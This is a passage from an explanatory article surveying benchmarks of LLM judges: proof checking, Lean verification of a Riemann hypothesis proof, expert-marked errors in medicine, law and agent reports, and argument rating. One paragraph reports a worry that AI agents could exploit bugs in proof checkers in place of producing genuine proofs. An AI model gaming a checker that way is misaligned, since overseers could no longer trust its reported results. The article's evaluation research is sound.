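| o3 | 95.1 | 37.7 | 90.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 56.3 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
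| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 85.9 | 97.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 89.9 | 97.6 | 83.5 |

Nearly all the judges accepted correct steps, but they differed in how many wrong steps they also accepted. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B approved almost everything. Pandit and colleagues give an example from a somewhat better judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. It was checking a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients must match. This doesn't follow, since *x* and *x*² are equal at *x* = 1 but have different coefficients. The judge accepted the step without mentioning the problem.

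Judges do better on whole solutions because they have several chances to notice an error. The flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps on average, and rejecting any step is enough to reject the solution, even if that step is correct. When asked to name the first wrong step, GPT-5 was right for only 63% of the flawed solutions.

The low 6.3% figure for GPT-5 also depends on which models wrote the solutions. The percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed and that GPT-5 accepted 10 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 68 of the flawed solutions, and its mistakes were the easiest to catch, while the mistakes of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger generator, were the hardest.

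OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B judged proofs considerably better when it reasoned at length. But for the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single one.

Pandit and colleagues also used these data to test whether checking is easier than solving. Each of the three generators judged its own solutions, and in most cases it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as grounds for some optimism that a judge need not be as strong as the model it checks.

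However, the comparison favors checking. Suppose that 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are right. A judge that approves all ten without reading them agrees with the experts on 6, matching the generator's score. To beat that score, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore score higher at judging its steps than at writing them and still miss many of its own mistakes. Pandit and colleagues also note that the ranking of the judges roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a judge needs some of that ability.

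### How close are judges to human graders?

One benchmark suggests that by 2025 the best LLM judges were nearly as accurate as human graders. On 292 proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, compared with an estimated 90.4% for a human grader. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected all of them would have scored 64%.

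Mahdavi and colleagues found that a judge could also do well on these proofs without following their reasoning. They trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs, and it scored 75.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%. Both the topic and the formatting of a proof help predict whether it is correct. Models usually got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, often separated sections with a row of dashes. Such clues alone can't explain GPT-5's 89.3%, but we can't tell how much they contributed to it.

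A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B judge 204 proofs from recent competitions. With a general-purpose prompt, only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a strict prompt written for olympiad proofs, that share rose to 58%, but the judge also rejected 13% of the correct proofs, up from almost none.

Training the same model on human verdicts produced a similar improvement. With a more moderate prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems with a known answer, where half the solutions were right, the share of accepted solutions that were right rose only from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the model mostly learned to spot a bad style of proof, such as one with missing justifications, and did not become much better at the mathematics.

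*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., April 2026) tested newer judges on three sets of olympiad proofs graded by experts. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With correct and flawed proofs weighted equally, even the best judge was wrong about one time in eight. Some of these errors may be minor, because on two of the three sets a proof counted as correct only if it earned all 7 points.

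A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but they accepted incorrect proofs more often, with a false positive rate that was 13 points higher on average.

Naik and colleagues examined how the judges came to accept flawed proofs. In one case, the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In another, the proof left out part of a case analysis, and the judge supplied the missing argument without counting the gap as an error. One of their prompts makes use of this behavior by telling the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

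They combined this kind of specialized prompt with general ones to get 12 verdicts per proof, and accepted a proof if at least 8 were favorable. On one of the three sets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. So a smaller model can find many more errors than it reports under an ordinary prompt, but someone first has to discover which prompts work.

Judges also have to give partial credit, and they are still worse at it than people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They inserted errors into correct solutions so that each deserved a particular grade from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance,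 the experts scored 0.76, and no model scored as high. The sample is small, with only six problems, but it shows that even the experts' grades are a noisy standard.

*RealMath-Eval*, from June 2026, compares how well judges grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers that language models wrote to the same 14 problems while imitating students. The judges had the reference answer and the rubric. The table shows the percentage of answers for which each judge's score was at least two points away from the expert's.

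| Judge | Students' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers, every score was less than two points from the original. The models could solve high-school problems almost perfectly, so a lack of mathematical ability can't be the main reason for their grading errors. The errors occur partly because students' mistakes are more varied than models' and harder for a model to predict. Rewriting the answers in a different style didn't close the gap.

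Many of the disagreements were about how to award points. Gemini 3 Pro misjudged 64 student answers by two points or more. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how much to deduct for an error, and in 18 it was over unusual formatting or skipped steps. In the other 20, the judge was too lenient about a gap in the logic. The first 44 cases don't show that the judge missed an error, so the table overstates how often judges fail to follow an argument.

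### What happens when correct proofs are rare

Mahdavi and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried to automate their grading. They had GPT-OSS-120B write 24 proofs for each of the two hardest 2025 USAMO problems in their set. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 7. The paper reports this as "41/48 = 87.2%" accuracy, but 41/48 is 85.4%.

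GPT-5 accepted these proofs even though a much weaker model had generated them. Showing GPT-5 a correct solution didn't solve the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five verdicts. If GPT-5 had accepted each flawed proof with a 7 in 48 chance, independently on every verdict, a majority of five would have accepted only about one of the 48. GPT-5 seems to have repeated the same mistakes on the same proofs, and voting can't remove such errors.

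A false positive rate of 14.6% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how many of the proofs are correct. If a share *x* of them is correct, then

share of accepted proofs that are correct = TPR · *x* / (TPR · *x* + FPR · (1 − *x*)).

Suppose that one proof in 50 is correct and that the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs. The 90% is an assumption, because the rate can't be estimated from these 48 proofs. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judge would then accept 18 of the 20 correct ones and about 143 of the 980 flawed ones, so only about 11% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. That share would be much higher on easier problems, where more of the proofs are correct to begin with. It would be 41% if one proof in ten were correct and 86% if half were.

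The 11% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 48 proofs. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, which would put the share of accepted proofs that are correct anywhere from 20% down to 6%. GPT-5 has a lower error rate on *Hard2Verify*, but if one proof in 50 were correct, still only about 22% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. To raise that share to half, a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs would need a false positive rate below 2%.

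This problem is likely to appear in research mathematics, because models fail at most of what they attempt there. In *LemmaBench*, experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that the LLM judge had accepted, so between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs were wrong. This happened even though correct proofs were not especially rare, since GPT-5, judging its own work, accepted proofs of about 30% of the lemmas in one version of the test.

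An unreliable judge can still help choose among many attempts. On an easier problem from the same USAMO, Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs, used a knockout tournament to reduce them to 16, and had GPT-OSS-120B judge each of these 32 times. The proof with the highest average score was correct in half of the trials, whereas a simpler selection method never found a correct one. The tournament method makes a correct proof more likely, but someone still has to check the proof it selects.

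### What a formal proof checker settles

Mathematicians can avoid the judge by writing the proof in a formal language. In Lean, the most prominent such system, both the theorem and its proof are computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works properly, it never accepts a flawed proof, however persuasive, so the base rate of flawed proofs doesn't matter.

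Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one somebody wanted to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code has "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The statement is now trivial, because *n* is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1, which are both odd. Lean will accept the proof, and only a reader can notice that it doesn't prove the conjecture.

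The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much work a careful check takes. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four tests from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog.

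The first test was whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Finally, several separately written programs checked the proof, in case Lean's own kernel had a bug. Rubinstein (2026) also ran his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

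The precaution about the kernel was reasonable. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked to. His own checker, which the communities used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

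Few theorems have a formal statement that experts examined before anyone had a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But the code doesn't always cover what the paper claims. In a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

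A human or an LLM judge then only has to compare one statement in ordinary language with one in code, instead of checking the whole proof. This can still be difficult when the statement uses new definitions, since each of them could be subtly wrong.

A formal proof also doesn't have to be understandable. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although the Lean code had settled the theorem.

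## How well do judges find errors that experts have marked?

No program can check a diagnosis or a court judgment the way Lean checks a proof, but experts can find and explain the mistakes in such work, and researchers can use those findings as ground truth to test LLM judges. On short solutions and arguments, LLM judges do about as well in medicine and coding as in mathematics. They do much worse on the long reports of research agents, and they often reject flawed work for reasons that differ from the experts'.

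### Noticing, locating and explaining

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of solutions and arguments whose errors are known. One question is whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation *a* ∗ *b* = *a* + *b* + 3. Among other things, a group requires that (*a* ∗ *b*) ∗ *c* equal *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*). Both equal *a* + *b* + *c* + 6, and the other requirements also hold, so the answer is yes. The second step of the flawed solution leaves out one of the 3s, which makes the two sides unequal and leads to the wrong conclusion that the rational numbers do not form a group under this operation.

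A judge that rejects this solution has detected that something is wrong. To locate the error, it has to identify the second step, and to explain it, it has to point out the missing 3. Most accuracy figures for judges measure only whether they detect that something is wrong.

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgments that correctly preferred answer A to answer B. In one, the judge identified a conversion error in B. In the other, the judge accepted B's conclusion, "about 5 minutes", as correct and preferred A largely for its presentation. A test that counts only verdicts would score both judgments as correct, but anyone who used the second to repair B would leave the conversion error in place.

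A coherent explanation does not show that a judge's verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read judges' explanations and tried to infer the verdicts. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that wrong verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time.

### Medicine, science, code, law and Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* has five datasets, and their errors have different origins:

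- **Mathematics:** GPT-4 planted errors in correct solutions to 95 questions, and the researchers checked and revised them. The questions come from a collection that also covers physics, engineering and finance.
- **Science:** Experts, most of them with PhDs, reviewed flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level questions and rewrote many of them to fool non-experts.
- **Coding:** GPT-4 planted bugs in programs, and test cases confirmed them. Recchia and colleagues kept only the bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice. They also had GPT-4 write arguments for and against each program, which programmers checked.
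- **Medicine:** The errors are GPT-4's own, from exam questions that it mostly got wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** Models argued for both possible answers to each question, and two or three experts commented on every sentence. Lojban is a constructed language with a strict grammar, and its reviewers included the former chair of the committee that defines it.

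In the last dataset, the experts disagreed about 16% to 20% of the sentences, depending on the field. The tests left these out and so covered only the clearer cases.

Each judge decided whether a solution, argument or sentence was correct or flawed and described any error it found. A Claude model then compared this description with the experts'. The table gives percentages for o3-mini, one of the strongest judges in the 2025 tests. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

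| Material | Correct accepted | Flawed accepted | Balanced accuracy | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 96.5 | 2.2 | 97.2 | – |
| Arguments about programs | 95.6 | 13.3 | 91.2 | 59.9 |
| Surgery (sentences) | 94.1 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 81.9 |
| Medicine | 100 | 21.9 | 89.1 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 1.1 | 87.9 | 74.7 |
| Lojban (sentences) | 66.7 | 9.7 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| Science | 55.5 | 4.2 | 75.7 | 61.8 |
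| Law (sentences) | 92.4 | 51.5 | 70.4 | 45.9 |

Balanced accuracy in mathematics was well below that for programs and about the same as in medicine and surgery. But o3-mini accepted only one of the 95 flawed mathematics solutions, the lowest false positive rate in the table. Nearly all its mistakes in mathematics were rejections of correct work, whereas in medicine it accepted every correct answer and about a fifth of the flawed ones. Law had the worst result, but its 40 arguments concern only ten questions, so that result is very uncertain.

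Recchia and colleagues (2026) published an updated version at AAAI, an AI conference, with newer judges including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best judge explained 87.4% of the errors in mathematics, the highest figure for any field and slightly ahead of Lojban at 86.6%. Its F1 score for verdicts in mathematics was 0.87, lower than in every field except science. But F1 scores are a poor way to compare fields here, because a judge that accepted everything would score 0.67 in mathematics and 0.81 in surgery.

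### Where experts are better

In 2025, the clearest human advantage was in Lojban. An expert gave the right verdict on 92% of the sentences and explained 87% of the errors, while the best models managed 84% and 72%. In the 2026 version, o3 had caught up. Experts still scored slightly higher than the best model on verdicts in law, surgery, Lojban and program checking, but the differences were too small to mean much.

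In medicine, the best model explained 80% of the errors, while a single clinician explained only 34%. This gap probably exaggerates the model's advantage over doctors. The questions and answer key come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and the doctors often disagreed with each other. Even on the questions that Recchia and colleagues considered reliable, the two clinicians who created the annotations agreed only 52% of the time.

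Mathematics and science have no human baseline, so Recchia and colleagues instead gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the mathematics errors and 78.5% of the science errors, while the best judges without the correct solution scored 87.4% and 69.1%. Seeing a correct solution seems to help, at least in science. Even with the correct solution, o3 disagreed with the experts on about one in five science errors, so some of the judges' apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements about which error comes first.

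### Right verdicts without the right explanation

GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but explained the error in only 41%. So it rejected at least a third of them without giving the experts' reason. The stronger o3-mini had the same 34-point gap, rejecting 96% and explaining the error in 62%. Disagreement about which error came first could account for part of the gap, but a judge's rejection rate clearly overstates how often it finds the error that experts marked.

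The hardest test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and a human programmer in 26%. Recchia and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. The low human score is also a reason for caution about the test, because in most cases only one of the argument's two annotators, both programmers, had found any flaw in it.

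Omissions are another weak point for judges, which can notice one only if they know what the answer should contain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had judges choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error, on questions from medicine, law, mathematics, science and logic. On a set of especially subtle pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 81% of the time when the wrong answer contained an invented fact, but only 37% of the time when it left out an important qualification. There were only 30 omission pairs, so the 37% is consistent with guessing, which would give 50%. The best judge on omissions, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 57%, although it was one of the weaker judges overall.

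Li, Liu and colleagues also checked the explanations behind correct verdicts. The share that identified the relevant error or difference ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were so small that Gemini's true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 78%.

### Reports by research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches for information over many steps and writes a report with citations. Many different reports on a question can be good, so there is no answer key. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore planted flaws in records of agents' work. They chose one step or passage and had a language model rewrite it to introduce a particular kind of flaw, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the new version contained the flaw and that the original did not. This produced pairs of original and altered versions: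 140 with a flaw in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools such as search, and 200 in the final report.

Some of the changes are tiny. In one report, "selenate" became "selenite", which is a different compound, and in another, two citation numbers swapped places. Each judge scored the two versions separately with a rubric and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the success rates of some of the 14 judges, in percent.

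| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge succeeded on more than 45.7% of the reasoning flaws, 54.5% of the tool-use flaws or 47.5% of the report flaws. Because a tie counts as a failure, a score near 50% doesn't mean that a judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B scored zero on reasoning, almost certainly because it kept giving both versions the same score rather than because it preferred the flawed ones.

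Some ties are also reasonable. One planted flaw is "admit" in place of "admits", and a judge that gives both versions four out of five has hardly made a mistake. But trivial flaws don't explain the low scores. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only 52% of the time on the report flaws that involved invented facts, missing evidence or bad citations.

Judges did much better when they scored only the relevant step or passage. GPT-5.4 found 56% of reasoning flaws, up from 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%, up from 24%, so both still missed more than 40%. Gains on reports were similar. But this method tells the judge where to look, while someone checking a real report would have to score every passage and deal with the false alarms.

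Rubrics helped judges on reports. When the judges scored single passages, a rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23% to 57% and GPT-5.4's from 35% to 55%. Part of this gain may be mechanical, since an average of several scores is less likely to produce a tie than one overall score. Rubrics had mixed effects when judges looked for reasoning flaws, and Qwen3-32B's success rate on single steps fell from 34% to 21% with a rubric.

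Rubrics helped more when the judge reasoned step by step before scoring, but mainly for stronger judges on reports. The effect was again mixed for the agents' reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they reasoned first and compared the two versions side by side, which is also one of the more expensive methods. They did worse when they had to pick the original from a group with four to seven flawed versions.

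### Court judgments

Prosecutors in China can review final court judgments and seek a retrial if they find a legal error. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help with this, using real criminal judgments, some of which had the charge, prison term or fine altered. In one case, the court had convicted a man of contract fraud and fined him 5,000 yuan. In the altered version, he is convicted of ordinary fraud, his fine is 80,000 yuan and his sentence is three months longer.

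The models had to decide whether a judgment contained an error, identify which of the three elements was wrong, and correct it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had a balanced accuracy of 89.8% at detecting errors. It identified the type of error 94.8% of the time but corrected it only 74.1% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 85.7%, 89.4% and 50.9% on the same three measures.

Identifying the type of error looks easier than noticing the error only because the model was told that there was an error and had three options to choose from. Li, Zhang and colleagues also left out responses in the wrong format, which they acknowledge makes these scores too high. Correcting the error was the hardest task, even though the model was told which element was wrong.

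People did the same tasks on a sample of 150 cases. At noticing errors, they scored 49.5 and Qwen3-Max scored 48.5. These are macro-F1 scores, the average of one F1 score for flawed judgments and another for correct ones. It seems likely that the sample contained only flawed judgments, which would make the second F1 score zero and limit the average to 50. Guessing is a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-Max scored 88 on the full benchmark. If the sample did contain only flawed judgments, people noticed about 98% of the errors and Qwen3-Max about 94%, but we would know nothing about their false alarms.

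People were further ahead on the other tasks. They scored 100 on identifying the type of error, compared with 92 for Qwen3-Max, and 70 on correcting it, compared with 54.

These results are much better than o3-mini's on the legal arguments in *FindTheFlaws*, where it accepted half of the flawed sentences. The models are newer, but the errors are also easier to check. Many of the altered judgments impose a penalty outside the legal range, so an LLM judge that knows the range only has to compare numbers. A flawed sentence in a legal argument may instead misstate a doctrine or apply it to the wrong facts. An LLM judge's accuracy in law therefore depends heavily on what it has to check.

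### Do planted errors predict performance on natural ones?

Researchers plant errors because it's cheaper than paying experts to find existing ones, and because they then know exactly where each error is. But a judge that catches planted errors may not catch the mistakes that models make on their own.

In the results from Recchia and colleagues, o3-mini accepted only 1% to 4% of the solutions and programs with planted errors, but 10% to 52% of the flawed items in medicine, surgery, law and Lojban. The errors in those four subjects came from models' own attempts to answer a question or defend an answer. This gap gives some reason for concern, but the subjects and formats differ too, so the origin of the errors may not explain it.

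Li, Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, although both sets of errors were synthetic. They had GPT-4o and then Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant errors in answers to the same questions. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on Claude's errors, even though the two sets were rated equally subtle. The ranking of the judges was similar across the two sets for most kinds of error. Planted errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges, but they are a poor guide to how many errors the chosen judge will miss.

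Planted errors could be harder or easier to find than natural ones. They could be harder because a planted error is usually the only one in otherwise good work, whereas the flawed olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify* contained about five wrong steps each. Natural failures can also be glaring. Wang and colleagues describe a report on Canada's policy toward autonomous weapons that broke down into strings of repeated words. But planted errors could be easier to find because an edited passage may clash with the text around it, whereas a model that misunderstands something from the start can build a consistent argument on the mistake.

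The closest thing to a direct test is *RealMath-Eval*, which uses school mathematics. Judges were less accurate when grading real students' answers than when grading models' imitations of student answers to the same problems, so in this case using synthetic errors overstated the judges' accuracy.

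## How well do judges rate arguments about disputed questions?

Researchers test LLM judges on philosophy, politics and other disputed subjects by comparing their ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. On an August 2026 index of such abilities, the best model scored 74 out of 100, but noise in the experts' ratings accounts for about a third of the 26 missing points.

### Judging the argument instead of the conclusion

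LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of rated arguments that Cooper and colleagues built at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It now contains 560 texts that each take a position, 1,461 arguments against those positions, and 2,140 expert ratings of the arguments. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI.

One of the positions is that facts alone can establish a moral duty. The argument for it is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, and three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a sound critique, which is that the second premise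 is the moral one because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts could rate both critiques without settling whether facts can ever establish a duty.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the mistaken critique at 0.9. It argued that the first premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief it describes. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without much reasoning.

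The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true, clarity is how well a reader can determine its meaning, and dead weight is the share that contributes nothing. The experts also rate whether the critique sticks to a single issue. For the overall rating, they start with strength times centrality, which is roughly the proportion of the position that the critique refutes, and then adjust for insight, errors and padding.

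Experts often split a critique's score between strength and centrality differently. Suppose a critique calls some property essential to a voting system and shows that approval voting lacks it, but the property isn't important. One expert may see a successful attack on a minor point, and another a failed attack on a major one. Multiplying strength by centrality should give a low number in both cases, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

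For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues had language models write many critiques, then kept some on which the best LLM judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This probably makes the dataset harder for LLM judges than ordinary arguments would be. But a judge could also infer a critique's quality from its style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. Some judges don't use this clue. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B initially rated 29% of the weakest model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher. Training it on the experts' ratings improved its judgment.

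### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a judge's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the judge's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the experts' average, and a score of 0 means the two are unrelated.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined this score with two other benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

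| Benchmark | What the model does | Score | Estimated ceiling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | Correlation with experts | About 85 | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences | Logical consistency | 100 | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers decision-theory questions | Accuracy | About 100 | 20% |

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. For example, the probability a model gives to a claim *A* should be at least as high as the probability it gives to "*A* and *B*". The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand. A model that breaks many of them is unreliable, but a model could satisfy them all and still be wrong.

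Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index as of August 10, 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling is 91, based on a ceiling of 85 for LMCA, which has 60% of the weight, and 100 for each of the other two benchmarks, which have 20% each. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because perfect scores on the other two would contribute only 40 points. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below the ceiling on both LMCA and ACCoRD.

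Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and AI companies have released stronger models since August. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

An earlier test, from September 2025, used a smaller version of the dataset and a different measure. Cooper and colleagues counted how often a judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts had rated further apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080. So GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance, while GPT-5, released a year later, had less than half the error of random ratings.

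Reasoning at length before rating made little difference in these tests. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning may help newer models more. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

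### Decision theory with an answer key

DTBench, the third benchmark in the index, covers a field that also appears in LMCA, but its questions have correct answers. The questions concern situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do or what somebody has predicted.

A question about what a theory recommends can have a correct answer even when people disagree about which theory is right. Newcomb's problem is a well-known example. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Decision theorists disagree about whether to take both boxes, but they agree that evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one, because it favors the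 act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome.

DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked them all. Another 130 questions concern a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count toward the score. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

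Models score close to the ceiling on decision-theory questions with known answers, but even the best score well below it when rating arguments. This fits the idea that models do better where answers are checkable, but it's weak evidence about judging, because DTBench tests whether a model can answer a question, while LMCA tests whether it can assess somebody else's argument. LMCA also covers many subjects besides decision theory, and models may do better or worse on its decision-theory arguments than on the rest.

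We can't find the size of the gap by subtracting one score from the other, because a correlation and an accuracy are in different units. Suppose a judge labels arguments as good or bad and is right about 85% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. Its accuracy is then 85%, whatever the share of good arguments. But the correlation between its labels and the true ones is 0.70 if half of the arguments are good, and 0.51 if only one in ten is.

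A correlation also ignores whether ratings are too high or too low overall. A judge that rated every argument 0.2 higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but all its ratings would be wrong if the exact values mattered. A gap of "28 points" between an accuracy of 98% and a correlation of 0.70 therefore has no clear meaning. It's safer to compare each score with the highest one achievable on the same test.

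### Debate speeches

Other studies use ratings from many ordinary raters instead of a few specialists. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches for debates on 76 topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. Human debaters gave 152 of them, and older automated systems, including GPT-2, produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

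Some of the judges agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than that. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. Size and general ability didn't fully explain the differences, though, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3 agreed with people less than some weaker models did.

The stronger judges ranked the speeches in a similar order to the human raters but gave them lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with individual human scores better than Llama 3.1 70B did, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. Which of the two looks like the better judge therefore depends on the measure reported.

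Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out individual extremes. Averaging can explain why a single judge looks more extreme than the human average, but not why so many of the strong judges are harsher than that average. It also isn't clear that the judges are wrong, since GPT-2 was a weak model from 2019 and 1.5 may be a fair score for its speeches.

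All five judges in this part of the study, including models from other companies, also preferred new speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of the expert human debaters. But nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so we can't tell whether people would agree. The judges may have rewarded the tidier format, since GPT-4.1 wrote in paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

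### Rankings of short arguments

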